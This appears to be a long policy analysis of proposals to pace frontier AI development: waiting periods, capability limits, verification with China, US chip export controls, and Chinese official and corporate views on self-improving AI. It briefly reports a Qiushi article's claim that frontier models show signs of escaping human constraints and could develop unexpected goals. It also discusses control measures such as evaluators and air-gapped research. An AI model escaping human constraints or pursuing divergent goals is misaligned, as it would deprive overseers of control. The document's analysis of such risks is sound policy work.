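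Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses the 14-day wait as hopelessly inadequate. Even if all progress stopped during each wait, the waits for six more generations of models would delay progress by only 84 days in total. Lifland is more positive, partly because companies would get practice at waiting.

### Limits on capability, and an accord on oversight

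OpenAI published a plan on the same day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise that limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. The proposed measure is perplexity, which has the drawbacks that Pachocki and Kaplan have described.

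Amodei's waiting period limits how quickly models can contribute to research, whereas Altman and Brockman would limit how capable the models are. A capability limit adapts better to surprises. If progress suddenly accelerated, a company would reach the limit sooner and have to stop, but a fixed waiting period would let it continue with a larger gain in each generation.

It is hard to decide when safeguards are good enough. Lifland argues that the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid disputed judgements, and would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research. A cap does not require anyone to prove that a model is safe. But it would slow safe research along with dangerous research, and a company could still advance by using better methods on the chips it was allowed.

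Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare several of these rules before an acceleration starts, because it would move faster than lawmaking. They do not choose among the rules. Their priorities are to find out how much research companies have automated, to develop ways of steering and constraining an intelligence explosion, and to help society adapt to one. The constraints they propose include limiting how much capabilities may rise in a given time, pausing particular research workloads in a data centre, and confining some automated research to computers with no outside connection.

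Because the group includes senior people from both Anthropic and OpenAI, its support for outside oversight carries some weight. The group also warns that a government with the power to slow research might slow every company except the one it favours, a danger that the two companies' own plans largely leave out.

So far the US government has chosen a much milder approach. At the end of September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits, and reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments legally binding.

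Amodei notes that the accord also recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Such oversight can show whether a company follows its own rules, but it slows the company down only if those rules do. As long as the commitments are voluntary, a company that finds them too burdensome can drop them.

### Slowing down while withholding chips

Amodei combines his proposal to slow down with support for strict export controls. According to Bauschard, he argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. On this view, export controls allow a longer slowdown by extending that lead.

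He wants both because he hopes to gain a year or two for safety work, but the United States led China by only about seven months in August. If China kept its old pace, a slowdown that delayed the United States by 12 months would leave it five months behind. To avoid that, the United States would need a longer lead, which Anthropic's *2028* aims for, or China would have to slow down too.

By Lifland's estimates, the waiting period would use two to five months of the seven-month lead. The United States could therefore adopt it alone and stay ahead, but it would gain much less time than Amodei thinks is needed, and Lifland thinks even more is needed.

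Slowing down may shrink the American lead less than this arithmetic implies. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Anthropic was urging tighter controls on the grounds that Chinese companies were rapidly closing the gap through distillation. A company that advances by copying has less to copy when the leader slows down. If copying accounted for half of China's progress, an American slowdown would slow China as well, and the lead would shrink more gradually. *America First* calls the United States the only country able to produce a frontier model and asks whether it could therefore control the pace of AI development alone. Anthropic's account of how China is catching up makes that possibility harder to dismiss than its warnings about China suggest.

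Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Amodei as expecting his measures to widen the American lead significantly "over the next 3-5 years". If AI takes over most AI research in 2027, much of that widening would come too late. Slowing AI development would give the controls more time to work before AI reaches that point.

Combining export controls with talks is harder to defend as a route to an agreement with China. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It proposes using the threat of trade restrictions to win a deal that binds both sides. Such a threat works only if the United States would relent once China agreed, and Amodei wants to keep the controls while the two countries talk. A critic interviewed by Global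 Times called it contradictory to seek China's cooperation while restricting its development.

The two aims are partly compatible, since rivals can cooperate on dangers that threaten both. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents while keeping the export controls in force, and Amodei welcomes the hotline in his second essay. But a slowdown would require China to stop catching up, while the hotline requires no concession from either country.

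Withholding chips therefore helps the United States slow down on its own for a limited time. The two policies conflict if safety needs several years, because the United States would then need China's agreement, and the controls are among the things China would want to negotiate.

Amodei also supports the controls for reasons that do not depend on a slowdown. In September 2025, a year before he proposed one, he described selling advanced chips to China as "mortgaging our future as a country", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). He expects that a lead in AI would let China dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. Bauschard accepts that the United States must remain competitive but objects that Amodei never explains how a better model would lead to military dominance. Drones also require factories, minerals and engineers,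 and Amodei assumes that AI that might escape human control would still obey the Chinese state.

### Checking that a rival has slowed down

Any agreement with China would depend on verification. Anthropic says AI is harder to check than nuclear missiles because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, the chips and data have many other uses, and a company that secretly continued while others paused could take the lead. The Soviet Union and the United States verified the removal of a whole class of missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but Anthropic notes that the inspection methods and trust behind such treaties took decades to build.

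How hard the task is depends on the rule.

| Rule | What an inspector would have to establish |
|---|---|
| Waiting period before a model does AI research | Which model did which work inside each company |
| Limit on capability | How strong unreleased models are, and whether their safeguards are adequate |
| Cap on compute for AI research | How many chips work on research and how many serve customers |
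| Full pause | That no large project continues anywhere |

Embedded evaluators could enforce a waiting period at American companies because they would see the work from inside. For China to accept the same rule, each country would have to let the other's inspectors, or inspectors both trusted, watch its most valuable research. A cap on compute would be less intrusive, since inspectors can count chips and data centres without reading code, but they would still have to distinguish research from ordinary use of the same chips.

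*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which Chan and colleagues cite, describes several overlapping ways to check compliance. Security features built into chips could record how people use them, separate devices attached to the chips could monitor the same activity, and whistleblowers could report what the equipment misses. If the methods fail independently, three that each miss 40% of violations would together miss about 6%. But engineers have yet to build or seriously test many of these devices, and a government that hid a project well might defeat several methods at once.

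*AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) argues that verification technology would let both countries pace AI development without relying on trust alone, as inspection tools did for nuclear weapons. IFP recommends that Washington use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures jointly.

Verification does not have to be perfect if, as Katzke and Futerman assume, mutual restraint is worth far more than winning alone. But countries that expect the critical point in 2027 would have to rely on existing methods: intelligence agencies, chip counts, and people inside the companies.

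### Companies that warn and race

Many critics doubt that AI companies should design these rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that each of the three steps benefits Anthropic. A law that required competitors to adopt practices Anthropic already follows would require little change from Anthropic. Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

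Karpf criticizes the embedded evaluators most sharply. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but those supervisors are backed by the government and the threat of heavy fines. AI companies also pay far more than most evaluators earn, so evaluators may seek jobs at the companies they inspect. Karpf compares the arrangement to the energy company Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose its fraud. Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence strengthen this criticism, although METR publicly objected to them.

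The proposals in Amodei's second essay to make evaluators compulsory and let the government block a training run would provide the legal force that Karpf found missing, but not the money to compete for staff. Some of the essay's other positions are hard to explain by self-interest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that compliance should not protect a company from being sued.

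Commercial pressure is clearer in what Anthropic does alone. It proposes 60 to 90 days for everyone but has adopted 14 days for itself. According to Parekh, the company's share price rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the measures. This is weak evidence, but investors apparently did not expect the plan to cost the company much.

*What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) describes the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September, days before Amodei's first essay, and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" while their staff privately feared that it could kill everyone. Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should stop unconditionally, whatever its competitors do.

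The companies usually defend themselves by arguing that stopping alone would hand the lead to someone less careful. Amodei adds that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, because good job candidates and customers start to demand the same practices elsewhere. He admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that a company can set an example from second place, and that the practices Anthropic is spreading are still far from adequate.

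This defence works better for measures that burden a company lightly than for those that burden it heavily. Embedded evaluators barely delay a company's models, and within weeks of Anthropic's commitment to them, the White House accord recommended something similar to the rest of the industry. A wait of several months would delay models substantially, and Anthropic has so far declined to adopt one before its competitors do.

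## Chip export controls under short and long timelines

Export controls reduce the compute that China has now, but they may also push China to build its own chip industry sooner. Their value therefore depends on when compute matters most. If AI takes over most AI research in 2027, the chips each country can use that year will matter most, and a Chinese chip industry that matures years later will come too late to change the result. If AI takes over in the 2030s, China may have the chips by then anyway, possibly in part because of the controls.

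### The trade-off in numbers

Rhodium Group quantified this trade-off in December 2026 by comparing two American policies. Under strict enforcement, the United States stops smuggling and remote access and withdraws the licences for Nvidia's H200 chip. Under freer access, President Trump takes a more transactional approach to Beijing, and Chinese companies rent American chips through the largest US cloud providers. The figures show the compute gap, which is the ratio of the stock of compute in the United States to all the compute available to Chinese firms.

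| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |
| Freer access | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |

In 2027, Chinese firms would have about 8% as much compute as the United States under strict enforcement of export controls and about 14% under freer access to chips. By 2030, China's own factories would matter about as much as American policy. If total American compute is the same in every case, fast growth in Chinese chip output would add 13 or 14 percentage points to China's share, and freer access would add about the same.

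For any given level of Chinese output, strict enforcement leaves the wider gap. But critics of the controls argue that Chinese output depends on American policy. A Chinese company that can't buy American chips has to buy Chinese ones, which gives Chinese chipmakers customers and money. If strict enforcement makes their output grow quickly, the right comparison is between strict enforcement with fast growth and freer access with slow growth. The gap in 2030 is then 5 times under both policies, but in 2027 it is 12 times under strict enforcement and 7 times under freer access.

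Even on the critics' assumption, strict enforcement leaves the United States much better off in 2027 and no worse off by 2030, at least on this measure. The United States could still lose if the controls pushed Chinese output above the fast-growth case, or if compute mattered most after 2030, when the Chinese industry the controls had helped create would still be growing.

A fivefold gap would also give Washington more leverage under freer access than under strict enforcement. With freer access, much of China's compute would be American and some of it rented, so Washington could cut off part of it quickly. Under strict enforcement, China would own the chips and the factories that made them. Opponents of tighter controls are counting on this leverage, but it works only if Washington would use it and if Beijing lets its companies become dependent on American compute, which it is trying to avoid.

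Strict controls can therefore be justified without a short timeline. If the controls do little to speed up Chinese production, and that production grows slowly, they make more difference in 2030 (17 times against 5) than in 2027. The date matters most to people who think the controls will backfire, because the benefit then has to come before the Chinese factories do.

Automation would also make a given compute gap matter more. Ryan Greenblatt's equation implies that widening the gap from 7 times to 12 times would increase the American advantage in speed by about 27% if research labour stayed constant, and by about 71% if AI did all the research. Both figures assume that the two countries devote the same share of their compute to research and that neither copies the other.

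Other estimates of the gap are broadly similar. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage at nine to one and argues that it matters more than a lead of a few months, because AI running on that compute will increasingly do the work of researchers and other workers. Anthropic cites a study with a forecast of about eleven to one if the United States strengthens its restrictions. Rhodium Group itself starts from about six to one. These estimates differ enough to leave a lot of room for error in the forecasts for 2030.

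National totals can also mislead, because companies do the research and do not share their chips. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. If the United States had nine times China's compute, split equally among five companies, each company would have only 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project. The AI Futures Project had seen no sign of such a project by August 2026, but a sudden American acceleration would give Beijing a strong reason to start one.

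### How quickly each control takes effect

A limit on remote access works fastest, because a company that rents its chips loses access to them when the contract ends. A ban on chip sales works more slowly, because it limits growth in China's computing capacity but leaves China with the chips it already has, which will keep working for years.

Restrictions on chipmaking machines take the longest to have an effect. They have little effect on China's compute in 2027, but a large one on how fast its chip output grows by 2030. Chinese firms cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and Anthropic reports that they also can't make large quantities of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. Anthropic wants tighter limits on older machines and on their maintenance.

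A government that expected AI to take over research in the 2030s could therefore sell chips to China but withhold the machines used to make them. If this kept Chinese output growing slowly, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold, the same as if export controls were strictly enforced but Chinese output grew quickly, and American companies would have kept the revenue from chip sales. A government that expected AI to take over research in 2028 would have more reason to restrict the chips themselves.

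A timeline can also be too short for new controls to matter. The rule on remote access that took effect in November 2026 gives data centres that already serve Chinese companies 90 days, or until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Companies then need months to train a model, so a loss of compute in the spring might not affect their models until the autumn. If AI took over research early in 2027, each country's starting position would depend mostly on the chips it had already installed. New controls help most if AI takes over research after they have had time to work but before China can replace the compute it has lost.

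### Anthropic's case for locking in a lead

Anthropic's *2028* is the fullest case for tightening controls before then. In the better of its two scenarios, prompt action has secured a growing lead of 12 to 24 months. In the worse one, the United States has not closed the gaps in its controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

Anthropic expects the lead to grow because more compute also helps researchers find better methods. Whether it does depends on how quickly followers copy the leader, so Anthropic also wants the US government to stop distillation.

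The paper doesn't derive the figures of 12 and 24 months, but one can work out what they require. If the gap was seven months in August 2026, as the AI Futures Project estimated, Chinese models were then level with American models of January 2026. For the lead to be 12 months at the end of 2028, Chinese companies would have to cover 23 months of American progress in 28 months, or about 82% of the pace that would hold the gap at seven months. For a lead of 24 months, they would have to cover only 11 months of progress, or about 39% of that pace.

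So a modest slowdown in China would be enough to reach the lower figure. To reach the upper figure of 24 months, Chinese progress would have to fall by more than half relative to the American frontier within about two years of the first rule on remote access. That could happen if most of Chinese companies' recent progress came from rented chips and copying, or if the American frontier accelerates sharply and China can't keep up. Without one of these, 24 months looks too high.

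Anthropic has stronger evidence on Chinese chips. It cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans in which Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The percentage would halve if Nvidia doubled its output and Huawei's stayed the same, so the drop does not mean that Huawei is shrinking. The figures also exclude other Chinese chipmakers and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

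The paper answers the worry about backfiring by pointing out that Beijing launched its main programmes for chip independence years before the controls. This shows that China would have tried anyway, but not that the controls made no difference. They make good AI companies choose worse Chinese chips, which subsidies for factories can't do. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) gives the example of GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that relies entirely on Chinese chips.

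All of the paper's main recommendations would also help Anthropic's business. Action against distillation would make its models harder to copy, and promoting American AI abroad would enlarge its market. Chip controls hold back competitors that sell cheaper models, and may leave more chips for American buyers. This is a reason to check the company's claims, especially the estimate of 12 to 24 months. The Huawei figures are based on published plans, which others can compare with actual production.

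### The case for selling more chips

In December 2025, Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, a decision that Jake Sullivan, the former national security adviser, called "nuts". Brookings argued in February 2026 that, under Sullivan's own framework, whether the decision was wrong depended on whether superintelligence was near. If it was, delaying China by a few years might give American companies a permanent advantage. Otherwise, the controls would shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market and let Chinese chips take their place.

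The article argued that superintelligence was not near. It said that AI progress seemed to have hit a wall and that leading models had become so alike that some analysts called them commodities. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba had also built popular models despite the controls.

Events have since undermined the claim about progress. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as before, and forecasters moved their dates earlier. By the article's reasoning, faster progress strengthens the case for tight controls. The article's conditional argument still stands, but it is incomplete even for someone who expects slow progress. Rhodium Group's figures show a wider compute gap in 2030 under strict enforcement unless the controls themselves cause Chinese output to take off. For the argument to succeed on a long timeline, either the controls must have that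 effect or lost sales must matter more than the compute gap.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, rejected the idea of a rapid takeoff in a post on X in August 2025. He argued that people who feared AI had expected one model to improve itself and leave the others far behind, but that the leading models had similar scores and companies kept overtaking one another.

This was good evidence that no company had pulled far ahead of the others by then. It is weaker evidence against acceleration, because companies that learn from one another can accelerate together. It also provides little evidence about a contest between countries with very different amounts of compute. The companies that kept overtaking one another were mostly American and could all buy the best chips, whereas Rhodium Group expects the United States to have 7 to 12 times as much compute as China in 2027.

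Jensen Huang's case for keeping Chinese companies reliant on American chips depends less on forecasts of AI progress. If recursive self-improvement is ordinary engineering, as he maintains, no single year is decisive and the long-run market matters most. His commercial interest is at least as obvious as Anthropic's. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) compares the Chinese market's hold on him to the hold of Tolkien's One Ring.

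Huang's argument has some historical support. Brookings cites James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, who documented cases in which badly designed export controls damaged the technological advantage they were supposed to protect. But Huang's argument depends on China continuing to buy American chips if it can. According to Brookings, Beijing attached conditions to the H200 imports it approved so that its own chip industry would keep developing. If Beijing will pursue independence whatever Washington does, selling more chips brings in revenue and gives China more compute in the meantime, but does little to make China dependent on American chips.

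### Reasons that need no takeoff

Many arguments for the controls would hold even if AI never improved itself. The official argument is military. In a statement on the controls of 2022 and 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs them, described their target as chips "critical for military advantage". Anthropic reports that China's army already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support cyberattacks. The company also argues that if a Chinese company had built a model like Claude Mythos Preview first, Beijing would have been the first to use its ability to find weaknesses in software. Anthropic also fears that AI could aid domestic repression by replacing the many people mass surveillance now requires.

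These arguments support a different kind of control than a takeoff would call for. An army can run a swarm or a hacking campaign with a tiny fraction of its country's chips, so it hardly matters for these uses whether the gap is 7 times or 12 times. To limit them directly, officials would have to keep chips from particular buyers. A limit on total compute works indirectly, by reducing the quality of the best model that any Chinese company can train and the army can then use. This works only while Chinese companies can't copy or steal a better model.

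The takeoff argument is about total compute, because each extra chip could run more automated researchers. Someone who cares only about military use might accept sales to screened commercial customers, but someone who expects AI to automate research soon would object to those sales too.

### How compute and models get through

Restricted chips have reached China since the controls began, which makes the controls' past results hard to interpret. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an attempt by the research firm SemiAnalysis to measure the smuggling, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, that is about a million chips. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers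 to China. Huang told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled.

Enforcement depends on officials as well as rules. Rhodium Group describes the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying Chinese customers with American compute. Reports in November claimed that the Commerce Department had paused its investigation after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted BIS. Huang resigned over leaks about his relationship with a Megaspeed executive but returned within two weeks. He maintains that Nvidia complied with the controls. On 23 November the department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its trade blacklist.

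Renting chips abroad was legal because BIS had issued an opinion in 2009, confirmed in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network did not count as an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

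BIS was stricter about ownership. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need a licence wherever they operate. Those subsidiaries could still rent the chips from someone else.

Anthropic describes networks of thousands of fraudulent accounts that collect its models' answers for distillation, and quotes an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called the practice a "back door" that the country's AI companies depend on. Anthropic has a stake in this, but Chinese state media is unlikely to exaggerate in its favour. The subject became urgent in Washington in summer 2026 with the release of Kimi K3, a powerful Chinese model that anyone can download. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) writes that the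 release compressed a year of unresolved policy debate into a single news cycle.

Chip controls and action against distillation partly reinforce each other. Training on another model's answers takes some compute, so Anthropic expects tighter limits on Chinese compute to make distillation harder too. But training on a stronger model's answers takes far less compute than discovering the same methods, so a company short of chips would probably give up most other work before distillation.

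Leaks also worsen the trade-off. Controls that many can evade still give China a reason to build its own chip industry, but leave it much of the compute it needs in the meantime. The United States may have been in this position for most of the period since 2022. If so, it has already suffered some of the long-run harm of controls without getting the full short-run benefit, and loosening them now would not persuade Beijing that American supply is reliable.

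### Whether the controls have slowed Chinese models

According to Anthropic, leading Chinese AI companies name a shortage of compute as one of their main constraints and blame export controls for it. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of receiving restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Anthropic notes that the people in China who call the controls futile are mostly officials and state media, who have reason to discourage their use. Executives also have reasons to complain, since they can use a shortage to excuse slow progress and ask for subsidies. But their statements are what one would expect from companies with far fewer chips than their rivals.

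The best Chinese models were about seven months behind in August 2026. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months, citing export controls, a crackdown on distillation and China's still-developing chip technology. This is only slight evidence that the controls are working, because differences of a month or two are within the error of such estimates and several causes are acting at once.

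Measuring the effect of the controls properly would require knowing how good Chinese models would have been without them. Brookings takes the success of DeepSeek and Alibaba as a sign that controls achieve little, while Anthropic attributes it to smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation. Past data fit both explanations because the controls were never tight enough to show which is right.

The next year should make them easier to tell apart. If Chinese companies lose much of their rented compute in 2027 and Anthropic is right about how much it helped them, the gap should widen to well over nine months by the end of that year. If the gap stays near seven months despite the loss, Chinese researchers can do more with domestic chips, or can copy more easily, than Anthropic believes. This test won't work if the US government licenses most of the rentals to continue, because the companies would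 then have lost very little compute.

### From the H200 to the remote-access rule

The United States both tightened and loosened its chip export controls within a year. In December 2025 Trump announced that it would license sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which is less powerful than the company's newest chips but far better than what China could previously buy legally. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Officials had previously refused applications to export such chips by default, but would now judge each one on its merits if the chip stayed below set limits on processing speed and memory bandwidth.

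The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American customers' orders or take factory capacity away from them. An independent laboratory in the United States must test each shipment, and the buyer must screen remote users of the chips. China may receive at most half as many chips of each model as American customers have received. Chips that Americans bought in earlier years count towards their total, which loosens the cap. The cap also applies to each model separately, so it does not limit China's total compute.

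The US government also charges for the trade. The law firm Morgan Lewis reports in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) that the government raised tariffs on chips of the same performance when it changed the licensing policy. Brookings puts the charge at 25% of the sale price and notes that some commentators consider it an illegal fee for a licence. By late February no chips had changed hands, because American security reviews were continuing and the Chinese import rules were still pending.

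The November 2026 rule, by contrast, tightened controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know that the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of chip speed used in US export rules. A chip at the limit in the January rule counts for 21,000 units, so fewer than 600 such chips would reach the threshold, a small cluster by the standards of companies that train leading models.

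The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading a customer's work across several sites. It also applies when a centre starts to serve Chinese customers after the chips have arrived. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whoever the customer is, because the chips might be sent on to China. Shipments to American companies there are exempt if the supplier reports them.

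The rule does not ban remote access, however. BIS will decide on applications case by case. Approving many of them, together with the exemption for American companies, would let Washington route Chinese demand through US cloud providers, which is Rhodium Group's freer-access scenario. BIS could also refuse nearly all of them, which would be close to strict enforcement. Rhodium Group considers closing the unregulated routes necessary under either policy, so the November rule does not by itself show which one Trump has chosen.

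### The reasons officials gave

Neither decision cites self-improving AI as a justification. The January rule's preamble refers to American technological superiority and the national security benefits of leadership in AI, and it describes the conditions as a way to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. It does not mention self-improvement. A government that expected AI to take over research within two years would have had an obvious reason to ask for much more than keeping China's computing capabilities below its own.

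In the opening explanation of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argues that Chinese companies could use rented compute to train and run models that support military and intelligence work. Its examples include weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The explanation does not mention self-improvement either. BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose what people see in online shops and on social media, because it does not consider them a comparable threat.

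The text's repeated references to "Super Intelligence" reflect a change of vocabulary, not a forecast. As Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) explains, Executive Order 14434 directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in documents whose wording is not set by statute. A notice published on the same day about how agencies decide individual cases also uses the new term.

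Policymakers may have had recursive self-improvement in mind without giving it as a reason. A rule meant to slow China's automation of AI research would have much the same target as the existing controls, large amounts of compute for training and running advanced models. Earlier controls also had broader aims than their military justification suggested. Brookings quotes the historian Chris Miller, who traces the 2022 controls to a conclusion by the National Security Council that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, describes the December 2024 rules as an attempt to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its chip industry. Slowing China's AI has therefore been an American aim for years, but that aim doesn't imply a belief that AI will soon build its own successors.

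Politics explains the timing of the November rule better than any forecast does. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the Huang scandal. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported beforehand that the rule could help the department answer its critics. The department did not write the rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Rhodium Group says the rule came out days before Trump left to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

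A policy that depends on scandals and summits may not stay strict for long. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between its two scenarios, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and Trump's technology advisers keep gaining and losing influence. On a short timeline, inconsistent controls could waste the one or two years when strict ones would matter most. On a long timeline, each reversal gives Chinese companies another reason not to rely on American chips, even when they are allowed to buy them.

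## What the Chinese government and Chinese companies say and do

The argument for racing holds only if China is close behind the United States and pursuing the same goal. Official statements show which aims Beijing sets for its officials and what it wants foreigners to hear. Company statements show what researchers are attempting, though companies also want to impress investors. Spending is harder to fake, but the same data centre can serve online shoppers or run automated researchers, so spending is better evidence of how much China cares about AI than of what it wants AI for.

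### Adoption and self-reliance

China's main AI policy, AI Plus, aims to spread the use of AI through science, industry, consumer products and public services. The State Council (China's cabinet) set it out in August 2025. Its target for 2027, the year American forecasters associate with automated research, is more than 70% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, dates the current emphasis on growth in China's AI policy to January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model. Since then China has increasingly treated AI as a source of economic growth, encouraged its adoption at home and continued to seek self-sufficiency in everything from chips to software. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that Chinese policy has moved back and forth between control and growth since 2017, depending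 on how leaders judge the country's technology and economy. The emphasis on growth could therefore change within a few years.

China's pursuit of self-reliance in chips is poor evidence of its goal for AI, because a country would need chips that no foreign government can cut off whether it wanted to put AI in every factory or to automate AI research. A policy of promoting AI adoption does not rule out an interest in frontier AI either. The Wire China calls it a misconception to infer from Beijing's focus on deployment that China is "not AGI-pilled", slang for unconvinced that AI as capable as people is coming and will matter enormously.

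Some state money does go to companies at the frontier. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) lists a May report that the state semiconductor fund was negotiating to lead a financing round for DeepSeek, which would be its first public investment in a Chinese developer of language models. The investment would be consistent with Beijing wanting either stronger models or a large customer that designs its models for Chinese chips. A merger of the leading companies' research would be much clearer evidence that the state is racing, but the AI Futures Project had seen no sign of such a merger by August 2026.

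### A warning in the Party's journal

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an article on AI governance under the byline Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). The article says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It warns that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even endanger human survival. It also says that advanced agents continually evolve, which makes their abilities hard to predict with traditional assessments.

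*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who co-wrote the Carnegie study of policy cycles, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others think it may reflect the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. The key term, *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), is also looser than its usual English translation, "intelligence explosion". Some Chinese readers take it to mean a burst of intelligence, without the runaway process that Good described.

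The article itself better supports the cautious interpretation. The warning is one sentence at the end of a list of dangers that includes forged recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. 青原 recommends laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to keep AI under human control, but also wants to leave industry reasonable room to experiment. The article does not propose slowing down, and it ends by comparing AI to a swift horse that people must learn to ride.

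The journal probably published the sentence deliberately, because its website, 求是网, repeated it word for word eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). *弥合数智鸿沟 推动人工智能普惠发展* (2026), an article in the state newspaper *Guangming Daily*, raises similar concerns. It quotes a July speech in which Xi Jinping asked how people should live with machines that begin to think, and how to ensure safety when algorithms take part in decisions. The newspaper's contributors urge readers to guard against losing control of AI, but they write mostly about helping poorer countries learn about AI and get access to it. Loss of control is now an acceptable subject in official writing, but development is still the main one.

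The *Qiushi* article matters to the argument about racing mostly as evidence that Beijing knows what is at stake. Katzke and Futerman considered the possibility that a rival might not know, which is now harder to believe of Beijing. But a government could warn about recursive self-improvement while working towards it, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. New rules that limit automated research or require it to be reported would be better evidence that the warning had become policy.

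### Companies that want AI to improve itself

Chinese developers have been more direct about their aims than the government has. In March 2026 Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, told a state-backed technology forum that "self-evolution" would be AI's biggest trend over the next year. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that major policymakers and investors attended, and that Luo already saw a practical path to self-evolution.

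The most detailed result comes from Zhipu (also called Z.ai). In September it said an agent running on its GLM-5.3 model had built the software for serving a smaller model to customers. The agent looked for bottlenecks, rewrote low-level code, tested the changes and repeated the process. According to 澎湃新闻's *智谱唐杰披露首个RSI进展* (2026), the agent worked on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips and tripled the system's output in less than two weeks. The smaller model then handled more than 62 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in six days of public use.

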